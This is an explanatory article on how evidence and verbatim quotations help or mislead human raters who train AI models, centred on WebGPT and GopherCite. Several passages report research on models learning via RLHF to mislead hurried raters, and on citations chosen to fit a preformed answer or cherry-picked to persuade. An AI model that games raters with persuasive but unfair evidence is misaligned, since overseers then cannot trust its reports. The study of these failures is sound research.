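# Supporting evidence and verified quotations as aids to human evaluators

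## Why raters are given evidence, and what they must check

In the training and testing of AI language models, supporting evidence is any source, passage or quotation that a model attaches to a claim so that a person can check it. That person is often a rater, someone who judges a model's answers so that developers can train the model or measure its quality. Raters frequently cannot tell whether a factual claim is true, and around 2021 laboratories began to build models that give them evidence to check. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to collect passages from web pages while it researched an answer (*WebGPT*, 2021). Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model called GopherCite to back its answers with a word-for-word quotation (*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, 2022).

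Evidence can help a rater catch a false claim, but it can also make a false claim look better than it would without evidence. This matters because developers rely on the ratings.

### How ratings become a training signal

Nobody has a formula for a good answer to an open question. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed to learn one from human feedback and then train an AI system against what had been learned. For question answering it works roughly like this. A model writes two answers to the same question, and a rater marks one as better or calls a tie. Once raters have made some thousands of these comparisons, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the votes. It takes in a question and an answer and puts out a single number, *r*. Nakano and colleagues scaled the number so that the gap between two scores gives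 the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a rater will prefer either one. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the model to fit the raters' votes as closely as possible, counting a tie as half a vote for each answer.

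Developers can then use the score in two ways. In best-of-n, the model writes *n* answers and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. Nakano and colleagues set *n* to 4, 16 or 64. This needs no further training, only more computing for each question. In reinforcement learning, developers use the score to train the model itself (the "policy") to make high-scoring answers more likely. They usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because enough training against the reward model produces answers that it scores highly but people do not like.

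Any systematic mistake by the raters gets into the score, and selecting answers by that score magnifies it. If confident wrong answers win slightly more votes than they should, the reward model will score them a little too high. Best-of-64 then picks the highest-scoring of 64 answers, any of which could be one of these overrated wrong answers.

### When the rater cannot check

The scheme assumes that judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues stated this assumption and named yes-or-no questions as an exception, because anyone can answer "yes", but a rater has to solve the problem to know whether that answer is right.

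Many factual claims are hard for raters to check. Nakano and colleagues noted that fact-checking often takes expertise, even with a search engine. Their raters had so much trouble spotting subtle hallucinations (false statements that look plausible at a glance) that the researchers did not directly test whether their model produced fewer of them.

Raters who can't check a text's claims may miss factual errors, and may penalise them less than other faults. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts, most of them written by language models and the rest reference texts from the datasets. A different group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing to answer lowered ratings the most, and factual errors lowered them much less. In a second experiment,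 the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either as an authority on the topic or cautiously, like a stranger to it, and then carefully checked a subset of the results themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general and missed more of them in the assertive texts. In the cautious texts, crowdworkers saw more factual errors than in ordinary answers, while the researchers found fewer.

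Assertiveness also correlated with rated quality at 0.68, but this is weak evidence on its own because good answers may simply sound more assured. The comparison with the researchers' own checking is stronger evidence, although they admit that their labels were not strictly unbiased either.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a hurried rater accepts it, and what score the reward model gives it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of training described above, raises the score. Acceptance may rise with the score while correctness stays the same. The false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that raters accept as correct, then goes up.

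They reported large increases in that rate, but the figures are in serious doubt. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, went through the code and found that in the reading-comprehension task the reward model never received the story that the questions were about, so it could reward an argument for little besides sounding right. The policy mostly received a short stub of the story. They re-ran one setting with the full text restored for both and a newer base model, and training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but the text still missing, the policy learned little beyond guessing.

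The original experiment is poor evidence about how often ordinary training produces misleading models. The repair, however, is fairly good evidence for the narrower claim that a judge without the source text can reward only plausibility. The judge was a reward model, but a human rater who knows nothing about the subject is in much the same position.

### Letting the model bring the evidence

Leike and colleagues proposed addressing the yes-or-no problem by asking for an explanation as well, since checking an explanation is typically easier than producing one. Evidence helps raters in a similar way, but it is not quite an explanation. Menick and colleagues point out that their method does not guarantee that the quotation is the reason the model gave the answer.

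The idea of attaching references to an answer came from research on search engines. In *Rethinking Search*, Metzler, Tay and colleagues (2021) complained that language models could write fluent answers but could not justify them by pointing to documents. They imagined a system that would support its assertions the way a properly written Wikipedia entry does. In their example, a user asks about the health benefits and risks of red wine. A search engine returns a list of pages that the user must read, while a language model returns a coherent paragraph with no sign of how authoritative it is. The imagined system would return the paragraph with references to its source material.

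Nakano and colleagues gave raters the sources behind each answer, an idea they credited to earlier work that had proposed it for people who search. They had two main reasons. Judging how well sources support a claim is much easier than judging whether the claim is true. It is also easier to write unambiguous instructions for, so raters agree more often and each comparison is more useful as training data. The reward model also received the references as input, so it could base its scores on more than tone.

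Giving raters evidence is part of a larger plan that Leike and colleagues called recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems trained on human feedback help people evaluate the next, more capable system. A model that supplies evidence for its own answers is helping with its own evaluation, so training rewards it for picking whatever evidence raters find convincing.

### Links, passages and quotations

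The least a model can offer as evidence is a bare link. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google dialogue model of the same name that showed users the web address of its source. Among responses that make explicit claims about the outside world, excluding very well-known facts, the paper defines "citation accuracy" as the share that cite such an address. Despite its name, this measure counts whether a link is present. A separate measure, "groundedness", covers whether authoritative sources can support the claims. Thoppilan and colleagues note that even grounding does not guarantee accuracy. It lets readers judge an answer by how reliable the source is and how faithfully the answer reproduces it, but with a bare link they must first open the page and find the relevant lines.

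A retrieved passage spares the rater a search for evidence. In WebGPT, the model marks extracts while browsing, the system stores each with its page title and domain name, and the rater sees them next to the answer. A verbatim quotation, in the strict sense, is text that a mechanical check has matched word for word to the named source. WebGPT's extracts were also copied from pages, so they differ from such quotations partly in how closely they are tied to the claim. A paragraph-length answer may rest on several passages, whereas GopherCite supports one short answer with one quotation. Menick and colleagues argue that this lets raters appraise the evidence faster and more specifically than a link to an entire page would.

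A two-line quotation is faster for raters to use than a link to the full page, but it leaves out the surrounding text, and someone other than the rater chose which lines to quote.

### Four questions about a piece of evidence

To accept a claim safely on the strength of its evidence, a rater would need the answers to four questions:

1. Does the source exist, and does it contain these words?
2. Do the words support the claim?
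3. Do they fairly represent the source and the rest of the evidence?
4. Is the source right?

This example, including its studies and numbers, is invented. A user asks whether the sound of rain helps people learn vocabulary. The model answers that people remember more new words if they study to recorded rain, and quotes a 2015 paper: "Participants who heard rain recalled 31% more words than participants who studied in silence."

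A text search finds the sentence in the paper, so the quotation is genuine. It also supports the claim, because if the paper is right, people did remember more words with the rain playing. If the model had claimed that rain improves exam marks, the same quotation would not have been enough. A rater who sees only the quotation would probably accept the answer.

But the next sentence of the paper reports that the difference had vanished a week later. In 2019 another laboratory repeated the study with twenty times as many participants and found no difference. The model had retrieved both papers but quoted only the first. The evidence is therefore unfair in two ways. The quotation is decontextualised, because the surrounding text changes its meaning, and it is cherry-picked, because the model left out the contrary result. The source is also wrong, as the 31% was a fluke.

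In 2017, nobody had tried to repeat the study. An answer written then that quoted both sentences of the paper would have represented the available evidence fairly but would still have been false.

The four questions differ a lot in who can answer them. A computer can check that the quoted words match the source. A careful rater can judge from the quotation alone whether it supports the claim, meaning that it is enough to establish the claim if the source is right. Judging whether the quotation represents the source fairly requires text that the rater isn't shown. To decide whether the source is right, the rater has to judge the truth of a claim about the world, which is the problem that evidence was supposed to relieve.

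### Verifiable and persuasive support

The clearest way to tell useful evidence from merely impressive evidence is by its effect on which claims raters accept. Let *t* be the share of true claims that raters accept, and *f* the share of false claims that they accept, which is the false positive rate. Verifiable support raises *t* and lowers *f*, while support that is merely persuasive raises both. Real evidence may well be a mixture of the two, for example raising *t* a lot and *f* a little.

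Overall accuracy can hide the difference between evidence that helps raters tell true claims from false ones and evidence that only persuades them to accept more claims. Suppose raters accept a share *t* of true claims and a share *f* of false ones. If a share *p* of the claims is true, raters judge correctly in a share *pt* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) of cases. Now suppose some evidence only persuades, adding 10 percentage points to both *t* and *f*. Accuracy rises by 6 points when 80% of the claims are true, stays the same when half are true, and falls by 6 points when 20% are true. Such evidence therefore appears to help raters whenever most of the test answers are right, as most are with a good model.

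Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. Citations raised trust even when they were random. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but checking may not have been the cause, since people who already had doubts may have been the ones who checked.

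Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, found something similar in votes from a public website where users compare two search-connected models. In a sample of about 800 conversations, they used a language model to label whether each cited page supported the claim it was attached to, then fitted the votes with the same kind of formula as the one above. Citations that supported the claim had a coefficient of 0.29, almost the same as the 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. A reward model trained on votes like these would presumably learn to give higher scores to responses with citations, more or less regardless of what the citations contain.

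Experts seem to do better. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a similar platform for questions about the scientific literature, reports a clear preference for relevant and correctly attributed citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 SciArena comparisons made by 102 researchers who had access to the cited sources. Other things equal, an answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, by annotators who had doctorates or were working towards them, mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list lowered an answer's chance of winning by about 10 percentage points. Four language models judging the same answers without the sources showed no comparable penalty.

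The gap between the public and the researchers could come from expertise, access to the sources, or the kind of question. The voting data can't separate these explanations because they are only correlations. Neither the voting data nor trust ratings measure *t* or *f*. To measure them, experimenters need to show raters claims they already know to be true or false, both with the evidence and without it.

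## WebGPT: answers rated on the passages the model collected

Nakano and colleagues did not run that test when they built WebGPT. They had people rate about 21,500 pairs of answers with the evidence attached, and released most of the ratings. Other researchers have since used the released ratings to study what raters respond to.

WebGPT started as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in sizes of 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5, a dataset taken from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations. Good answers are usually a paragraph long and can be written in many ways.

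### Browsing, quoting and answering

The researchers gave the model a text-only browser. At each step the model receives a summary containing the question, the part of the current page it has scrolled to, and a record of its past actions. It replies with one command, the browser runs it, and the model gets a new summary, which is its only memory of earlier steps.

| Command | What the browser does |
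|---|---|
| Search for a phrase | Sends it to the Bing search engine and shows the results |
| Click a link | Opens the linked page |
| Find some text | Jumps to the next place where the text occurs |
| Quote some text | Saves the text as a reference, if it is on the current page |
| Scroll, return to the top, go back | Moves around the page or to the previous one |
| End and answer | Stops browsing and moves on to writing |
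| End as nonsense or controversial | Stops without an answer |

If the model writes anything else, nothing happens, but the attempt still counts towards the limit on actions. The browser hides results and links from Reddit and Quora so that the model can't copy an answer from those sites. It also blocks any page that shares ten words in a row with the question or with the Reddit answer in the dataset.

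The model collects all of its evidence with the quote command. It writes out the text it wants to quote, and if the browser finds that text on the page, it saves the extract with the page's title and domain name. Browsing ends when the model issues an end command, runs out of actions (100 in the main evaluations), or reaches the maximum total length of extracts. If there is at least one extract, the model then receives the question and the numbered extracts, and writes an answer that cites them by number.

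When the model writes its answer, it has only the extracts it collected, not the full web pages. Raters compare the answer with the same extracts, and the reward model also takes them as input. If an extract misleads because the surrounding lines are missing, no later step restores those lines.

One randomly chosen test question asked why we decided that certain words were "bad". The largest model saved five extracts from three websites, but its answer cites only two of the extracts, both from the same Vermont Public Radio page. According to one, bad words tend to relate to things people don't like talking about in public, such as bathroom functions. The answer repeats this almost word for word, so a rater can check it in seconds. But the extract attributes the claim to one cognitive scientist, while the answer states it as fact. A rater checking for support would probably accept that.

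### How raters compared two answers

The model first learned to browse by imitation. People answered questions using a graphical version of the same browser, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to reproduce what they did. Imitation was unlikely to take the model far beyond the people it copied, so the researchers also collected comparisons between pairs of answers, each with its own references. The instructions set out seven steps:

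1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or should not be answered.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate the trustworthiness of each reference that the answer relies on.
4. Mark each claim in the answer with its level of support and its relevance to the question.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
6. Compare the two answers on unsupported and irrelevant information, on how useful their information is at each level of support, and on coherence.
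7. Weigh everything up and give a final rating for overall usefulness.

The comparison ratings used a five-point scale, from "A much better" to "B much better".

Raters did not have to do their own research. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Raters still had to decide which sources were reliable and which claims were too obvious to need a source. When OpenAI announced the system, it listed both as difficult judgment calls and doubted that the model had picked up much of the nuance. The seven steps did not require raters to check whether the extracts represented their pages fairly or whether there was contrary evidence.

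For the final rating, raters were to give top priority to whether an answer contained unsupported information. Next came whether it addressed the core question, then any additional helpful information, then coherence and citation errors, and, usually last, the amount of irrelevant material. A rater who followed this order would often prefer an incomplete answer with good sources to a complete one containing an unsupported claim.

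For most of the project, raters had to complete every step of the procedure in only 10% of comparisons, and in the rest they needed to give only the final rating. Towards the end, the researchers made the comparisons of unsupported information and coherence compulsory every time. A final rating alone therefore does not show how closely the rater looked at the references.

Training used only this final rating, reduced to better, worse or equal. The researchers also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other annotations, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. The annotations for trustworthiness and support, which concern the evidence most directly, could therefore affect the model only through the rater's overall verdict.

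### Data and cost

The project collected about 6,000 demonstrations, which took around 15 minutes each, and about 21,500 comparisons, which took around 10 minutes each. That comes to roughly 1,500 hours of demonstrations and 3,600 hours of comparisons. Fifty-six contractors did the work. Most had at least an undergraduate degree, and the five most active supplied about half of the data. Nakano and colleagues paid by the hour rather than by the task, and checked each newcomer's work during a paid trial.

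To measure consistency, the researchers and every rater judged the same set of about 100 comparisons. Raters agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when only one person called a tie. Picking one of the two answers at random would produce about 50% agreement.

The researchers trained the final reward models on about 16,000 of the comparisons and kept the other 5,500 for evaluation. Each doubling of the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8%.

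### Results on Reddit questions

The best system was the 175-billion-parameter model with best-of-64 selection. Each of the 64 attempts included its own browsing, so the attempts could visit different websites and save different extracts. The reward model therefore chose between sets of evidence as well as between pieces of writing. Raters preferred the selected answer to a single answer from the same imitation-trained model 68% of the time. They preferred answers from reinforcement learning without selection 58% of the time against the same baseline, and combining the two methods brought little benefit over selection alone. Nakano and colleagues suggest that selection may do better partly because the system can try many more websites before evaluating what it found.

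Writing the answer seems to have mattered at least as much as searching. The final answering step explained slightly more of the variation in reward-model scores than all the browsing before it, even though browsing takes many more steps.

In the main evaluation, raters compared the best system's answers with those of the human demonstrators, following the same procedure as for the training data. They preferred the system's answers 56% of the time, with ties counted as half. The researchers credit the human feedback, because imitation alone would not normally get past 50%. They note, however, that a model can also beat the people it copies by being less erratic.

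WebGPT may have won partly because it collected better evidence. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering*, sampled 20 of the test questions and checked whether the collected passages contained enough information to answer them. WebGPT's passages did for 85% of the questions, the demonstrators' for 50%, and passages from a plain Bing search for 45%. These percentages are rough because the sample is small, but the gap between WebGPT and the demonstrators is large.

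The other evaluation compared WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted Reddit answers, which rarely have citations. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers stripped all references from WebGPT's answers and hired new raters who had never seen the detailed instructions. A much shorter set told these raters to use a search engine to check any claim that wasn't obvious to them. The raters preferred WebGPT's answer 69% of the time. The best earlier system had beaten the Reddit answers only 23% of the time, though it used far less computing power.

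Nakano and colleagues trust the 69% figure less, although it is the more impressive of the two. Raters got only short instructions, so it is hard to know what they were rewarding. WebGPT's style differs from that of a Reddit post, so raters may have been able to tell which answer came from the model. Many Reddit questions also attract only a few low-effort answers.

### Did the references improve the ratings?

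Nakano and colleagues claim that references make feedback more accurate and less noisy. Both claims are plausible, but they argue for them without measuring them. No control group rated the same answers without references, so the 73% agreement rate has no baseline. The Reddit evaluation doesn't provide one. Its raters worked without references, but they also had different instructions and compared different answers, and the paper gives no agreement rate for them.

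Agreement is also not the same as accuracy. Suppose that one answer in each pair really is better, and that each rater independently picks it with probability *q*. Two raters then agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

which equals 73% when *q* is about 84%. Now suppose that in a tenth of the pairs the worse answer has a quotation so convincing that every rater falls for it, while nothing changes in the rest. Agreement rises from 73% to about 76%, because raters always agree when they are all fooled. Accuracy falls from 84% to about 76%. Evidence that persuades everyone in the same direction makes the ratings less noisy and also less accurate.

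The 74% agreement with researchers does not rule out this problem, because the researchers judged the same answers with the same references, and a misleading extract could have misled them too.

WebGPT's agreement rates don't look unusual next to those from later studies. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired 13 experts in fields such as biology, economics and law to choose between pairs of answers to Reddit questions. The answers came without a set of retrieved passages, but the experts still agreed with each other about 80% of the time. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports and agreed 71.4% of the time. When Miroyan and colleagues had experts re-judge 100 votes on search-connected models,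 the experts matched the users 68% of the time, excluding ties. These studies differ too much to rank, but there is no sign that raters with references agree more about which answer is better.

People do seem to agree fairly well about support itself. Chen and colleagues had three people mark each sentence of an answer as supported, partially supported or not supported by a set of passages. Their agreement was 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a similar scale, the experts judging research reports scored 0.43, and WebGPT's 73% is about 0.46 if chance is 50%. Some of the gap may come from easy cases, since many of the sentences came from answers written without any passages, and most of those sentences were plainly unsupported. Still, this is the best evidence for the "less noisy" claim, though it applies to the support marks, which WebGPT's training did not use.

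According to the same annotations, WebGPT's passages fully supported 95% of its sentences, compared with 85% for GPT-3.5 and 61% for Alpaca, a much smaller open model, when those models wrote from the same passages. Chen and colleagues suggest that training a model to write from evidence makes it more faithful to that evidence. WebGPT was trained to do this with demonstrations as well as ratings, so the 95% cannot be credited to the ratings alone.

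### What the released comparisons add

Nakano and colleagues released 19,578 of their comparisons. All of them come from the procedure with references, so they can't serve as the missing control group either. Researchers can still use them to check how predictable the ratings are and how closely they relate to support.

The ratings are hard to predict. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained a reward model on them. It reached 61.5% accuracy on comparisons outside its training data, while always picking the longer answer gets 55.7%. For most pairs, the model never learned to favour either answer confidently. The same method reached 70% on votes from a technical forum and 80% on artificially generated preferences. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, found that their own preference models, which had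 not trained on WebGPT's data, matched the raters' choices between 51% and 61% of the time. A public reward model that had trained on that data reached 76.5%, but it may have trained on some of the test pairs.

This seems to count against the idea that references produce clean training data, but noisy raters are only one possible explanation. Many of the pairs were answers to the same question from similar models, so they may have been close in quality. The later reward models were also much smaller than WebGPT's largest.

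The written comments are more encouraging. Raters could explain their choices, and Xu and colleagues compared 50 of these explanations with 50 from their own experts. One WebGPT rater noticed that an answer called pi bonds (a kind of chemical bond) the weakest, when its sources described them only as weaker than sigma bonds. The rater could catch this mistake without knowing any chemistry, which is how the references were supposed to help.

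Overall, though, factual accuracy came up in 20 of the WebGPT raters' explanations, compared with 36 of the experts'. Completeness was a deciding factor in 6 of the raters' explanations and 12 of the experts'. Xu and colleagues point out that judging completeness takes deeper knowledge than a few retrieved articles can offer. The WebGPT raters cared more about whether an answer was concise and specific. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two groups judged different questions, and because the experts had to write an explanation while the WebGPT raters could write a line or nothing.

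Xu and colleagues also tested whether support predicts the final ratings, using an existing program that scores how well a text agrees with its source documents. In 69% of 149 comparisons between a WebGPT answer and a human one, the program gave the higher score to the answer that raters had judged more factually accurate. For overall usefulness, the rating used in training, its agreement with raters was close to chance, at 50% when one answer was by a human and 54% when both were by models. They also trained a small model to predict the overall ratings, and including the passages in its input made almost no difference.

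Raters may have given support less weight than their instructions told them to. Both answers in most pairs may also have been well supported, in which case raters would have chosen between them on style and completeness. The program is imperfect too, and 149 comparisons is not many. But if support had strongly influenced the final ratings, the effect should have been clearer than this. A reward model trained on these ratings would have learned a good deal about what raters liked and probably rather little about whether the sources backed the claims.

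More recent work trains directly on judgments of the evidence. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) describes a reward model that grades how well answers are grounded in their sources. The model has four billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of WebGPT's largest model, and gives exactly the right grade 84% of the time on the paper's benchmark. The researchers then used its scores to train a model that writes answers.

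## GopherCite: answers that carry one verbatim quotation

WebGPT's raters marked how well the references backed each claim, but the reward model was trained only on their overall preferences. Menick and colleagues limited each GopherCite answer to one short claim and its evidence to one quotation, so that a rater could judge support with a single tick. They used those ticks in training alongside the raters' preferences.

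Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained GopherCite, a version of DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher, to answer questions and give evidence for its answers. They call this task self-supported question answering. *GopherCite*, their announcement of the system, compares the two models on how many times Lake Placid has hosted the Winter Olympics. Gopher lists 1932, 1936 and 1980, but the 1936 date is made up. GopherCite answers "two" and quotes a Wikipedia passage that gives 1932 and 1980. A rater who knows nothing about the Olympics can quickly check this answer against the quotation.

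### The claim comes first

GopherCite writes the claim, the title of the source document and the quotation as one string, with fixed markers between the parts. Software uses the markers to split the string for display. The software can also restrict what the model writes inside the quotation so that it matches the source exactly.

The source documents come from Google Search. The system sends the user's question unchanged, takes up to ten results, and cuts a long stretch of text from each page around the snippet that the search engine returned. If *c* stands for the retrieved text, the probability that the model writes a particular answer with particular evidence is

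$$P(\text{answer, evidence} \mid \text{question}, c) = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, c) \times P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{answer, question}, c)$$

This holds mathematically for any pair of events, and the evidence could equally come first. The order matters here because the model writes from left to right. It generates the answer from the question and the retrieved text, then generates a quotation to go with an answer it can no longer change.

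This order lets the researchers measure how likely an answer is without considering its evidence. They can also supply a finished claim, true or false, and have the model continue with a quotation for it.

It also means that the quotation need not be the reason for the answer. The model may have answered from the passage it quotes, or it may have learned the answer during its original training and then found a passage that fits. The output looks the same in both cases. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls the second case "post-rationalization". In its example, a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany cites a document because the document agrees. The citation is correct but not faithful, because the answer did not depend on the document.

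This still happens with recent models. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, compared an ordinary chat-style model with three search agents that had been trained from it using rewards for correct answers. On Wikipedia-based questions, roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful. None of the agents did better than the chat model, and one did slightly worse.

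WebGPT, by contrast, saves its extracts first and writes the answer from them. That doesn't guarantee faithfulness either, since the model could save extracts with an answer already in mind. The order may also matter less than retrieval. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared models that cite as they write with models that add citations after drafting an answer. They found a trade-off between coverage and citation correctness, but retrieval was the main influence on citation quality in both set-ups.

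In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, Filan (2022) asked Irving, a co-author of the GopherCite paper, whether the training objective amounts to making up convincing evidence for an answer. Irving replied that one at least knows which document the model was given. He sees finding out what the model really relied on as a task for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model.

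Whether the model writes its claim before or after finding the quotation makes little difference to a rater who is judging support, because a sentence that establishes the claim does so either way. But the rater doesn't see passages that disagree with the claim. Once the claim is written, only text that agrees with it is useful to the model, and the format has no place for contrary evidence.

### Training on "plausible" and "supported"

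Menick and colleagues had no good dataset of answers in this format. Nakano and colleagues had paid people to write demonstrations, but the GopherCite team put a few examples in Gopher's prompt, had it write tens of thousands of answers, and paid contractors to pick out the good ones. That left about 5,000 examples to start from. For the longer ELI5 answers in this starting set, the team got better results by having the model write only the claim, then using a program to find the most similar text on the page as evidence.

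Raters saw a question with two candidate responses, each consisting of a claim and a quotation. For each response they could tick two boxes:

- **Plausible**: the answer would be a reasonable, on-topic reply if the question came up in conversation.
- **Supported**: the evidence is "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true", with no extra information needed.

They then chose the response they preferred or declared a tie. If only one response had both ticks, they were instructed to prefer it.

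Raters judge separately whether a response is plausible and whether its quotation supports it, and a response can meet only one of these criteria. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside, and quoted a page containing that sentence. Raters marked this as supported but not plausible, since it doesn't explain why. When asked for a town in West Yorkshire on the River Aire with a rugby league team, it answered Castleford and quoted a line about Castleford's team. Raters marked this as plausible but not supported, presumably because the line mentions neither the county nor the river. Castleford does lie on the Aire, so even a correct answer can be marked as unsupported.

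The instructions warned raters that the answers came from an untrustworthy model that might be lying to them, but said that the quotations were always genuine. Raters were told to use only what was on the screen, which included the page title but no web address. They were also told to assume that Wikipedia, which was given as the source of the quotations, is always correct, although the system could quote other websites too. Software handled the authenticity of quotations and raters judged whether they supported the answers, but nobody was assigned to check whether a quotation represented its source fairly.

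Two details of the instructions make the ratings harder to interpret. Raters had to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false, so the mark partly reflects their own knowledge. When both responses were good, raters could favour the one with less to read, which rewards shorter quotations that include less context.

Crowdworkers had to pass a screening before they could contribute training data. In the first round, 100 crowdworkers judged 20 comparisons that the researchers had also judged, and the 24 who met the 85% agreement threshold joined the pool. Three more rounds brought the pool to 113. This screening should make the ratings more consistent, but people selected for agreeing with the researchers may well share their blind spots.

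The researchers first fine-tuned Gopher on responses that raters had marked as both supported and plausible. They trained for only 60 steps to preserve the model's general abilities and the variety of its answers. Then they trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 33,242 pairs of responses. It learned to predict which response the rater preferred and whether each response was both supported and plausible, with equal weight on the two tasks.

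GopherCite's reward model receives the question and the response but not the rest of the source page. The researchers withheld the rest so that the model would score responses using the same material as a human rater. As a result, if the next sentence on the page reverses the quotation's meaning, neither the rater nor the reward model can detect it.

The researchers constructed 5,817 of the 33,242 pairs from FEVER, a dataset of claims that annotators had checked against Wikipedia, instead of having people rate them. In some of these pairs, "yes" and "no" come with the same quotation, and only one answer fits it. In others, the same answer comes once with real evidence and once with random sentences. The researchers judged 50 such pairs and agreed with the automatic labels 87% of the time. These pairs train a reward model quite directly to favor a match between claim and quotation, which WebGPT's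 overall ratings seem to have done only weakly.

Finally, the researchers used the reward model's score to pick the best of up to 64 responses and to train the model with reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, they also subtracted points for malformed responses, such as those with no claim or with a quotation that did not match the source. Raters then judged responses from the improved models to start the next cycle. The team ran this cycle four times with short factual questions and twice more with ELI5 questions.

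### How often the answers passed

The main test used 115 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia, and 121 from ELI5. Several raters judged each response, and the majority decided. The table gives the share of responses that were both supported and plausible, with 90% confidence intervals.

| Response | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
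| Human answer, paragraph chosen by a person | 83.5% ± 5.7 | – |
| Human answer, most similar sentence | 51.3% ± 7.7 | – |
| Human answer, first sentence of the article | 19.1% ± 6.0 | – |
| Human answer, random sentence of the article | 3.5% ± 2.8 | – |
| GopherCite, fine-tuned only, single attempt | 50.4% ± 7.7 | 36.4% ± 7.2 |
| GopherCite, fine-tuned only, best of 64 | **80.0% ± 6.1** | 57.9% ± 7.4 |
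| GopherCite, reinforcement learning, single attempt | 60.9% ± 7.5 | 46.3% ± 7.5 |
| GopherCite, reinforcement learning, best of 64 (ELI5: best of 16) | 74.8% ± 6.7 | **66.9% ± 7.0** |

On Natural Questions, the best version of GopherCite came within 3.5 points of the human answers. That is a difference of four questions out of 115, far too few to show that the human answers were better.

Most of the improvement came from selection, which raised the fine-tuned model from about 50% to 80%. The reward model that selected the answers was one-fortieth the size of the model that wrote them. This fits the assumption that checking an answer is easier than producing one, at least when the evidence is attached. But selecting an answer also meant selecting a source, because each attempt used a single search result and the attempts cycled through the results.

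Reinforcement learning helped more on ELI5 than on Natural Questions. Menick and colleagues suggest that it makes a model's answers less varied, which gives the reward model less to choose from. They also used four ELI5 questions for every one from Natural Questions during reinforcement learning. But on ELI5, the share of plausible answers from the model trained this way fell as the reward model chose from more candidates. This may be an early sign of the reward model favouring answers that fit their quotations over answers that fit the question.

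The test questions were easier to support than typical ones. The Natural Questions items all had a known short answer and a paragraph that backed it. For ELI5, the researchers kept only questions whose top Reddit answer contained a link. They also reported results for the number of candidates that had worked best on each dataset, which probably inflates the results slightly.

Raters also compared GopherCite's responses with human ones, with ties counting as half. They preferred GopherCite's answer and evidence 49.5% of the time on Natural Questions and 42.9% of the time on ELI5, where the human answers came from Reddit. WebGPT's figure on ELI5 was much higher, at 69%, but GopherCite was compared only with Reddit answers that cited sources, which tend to be better than average.

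None of these figures measures how often the answers were true. Menick and colleagues' announcement describes the 80% as the rate at which participants found that GopherCite answered correctly and with satisfactory evidence, but the participants had ticked "plausible" and "supported". When Filan asked how many of those answers were correct, Irving did not think the team had computed a good estimate, but believed that false ones were quite infrequent. That may be true for ordinary questions, but many of the supported answers to questions designed to invite misconceptions were false.

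### The same answer with different quotations

The four rows of human answers in the table in effect test how raters respond to evidence, since they pair the same reference answers with different evidence. When the evidence was a random sentence from the right article, the answers passed for only 4 of the 115 questions, and Menick and colleagues attribute even those to some articles being very short. This suggests that raters weren't approving answers simply because they came with a quotation.

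The first sentence of the article did better, passing 19.1% of the time, because many questions are easy enough for an encyclopedia's opening line to answer. A sentence picked by a program for its word overlap with the question and answer passed about half the time. The raters were clearly reading the quotations and checking them against the claims.

Unlike GopherCite's raters, voters on the public Search Arena website rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. GopherCite's raters had passed a screening test, were told to judge whether the quotation supported the claim, and saw the quotation next to the claim. Any of these differences could explain the gap. The last is the most interesting because developers can display quotations this way for every user, but they can't screen or instruct the public.

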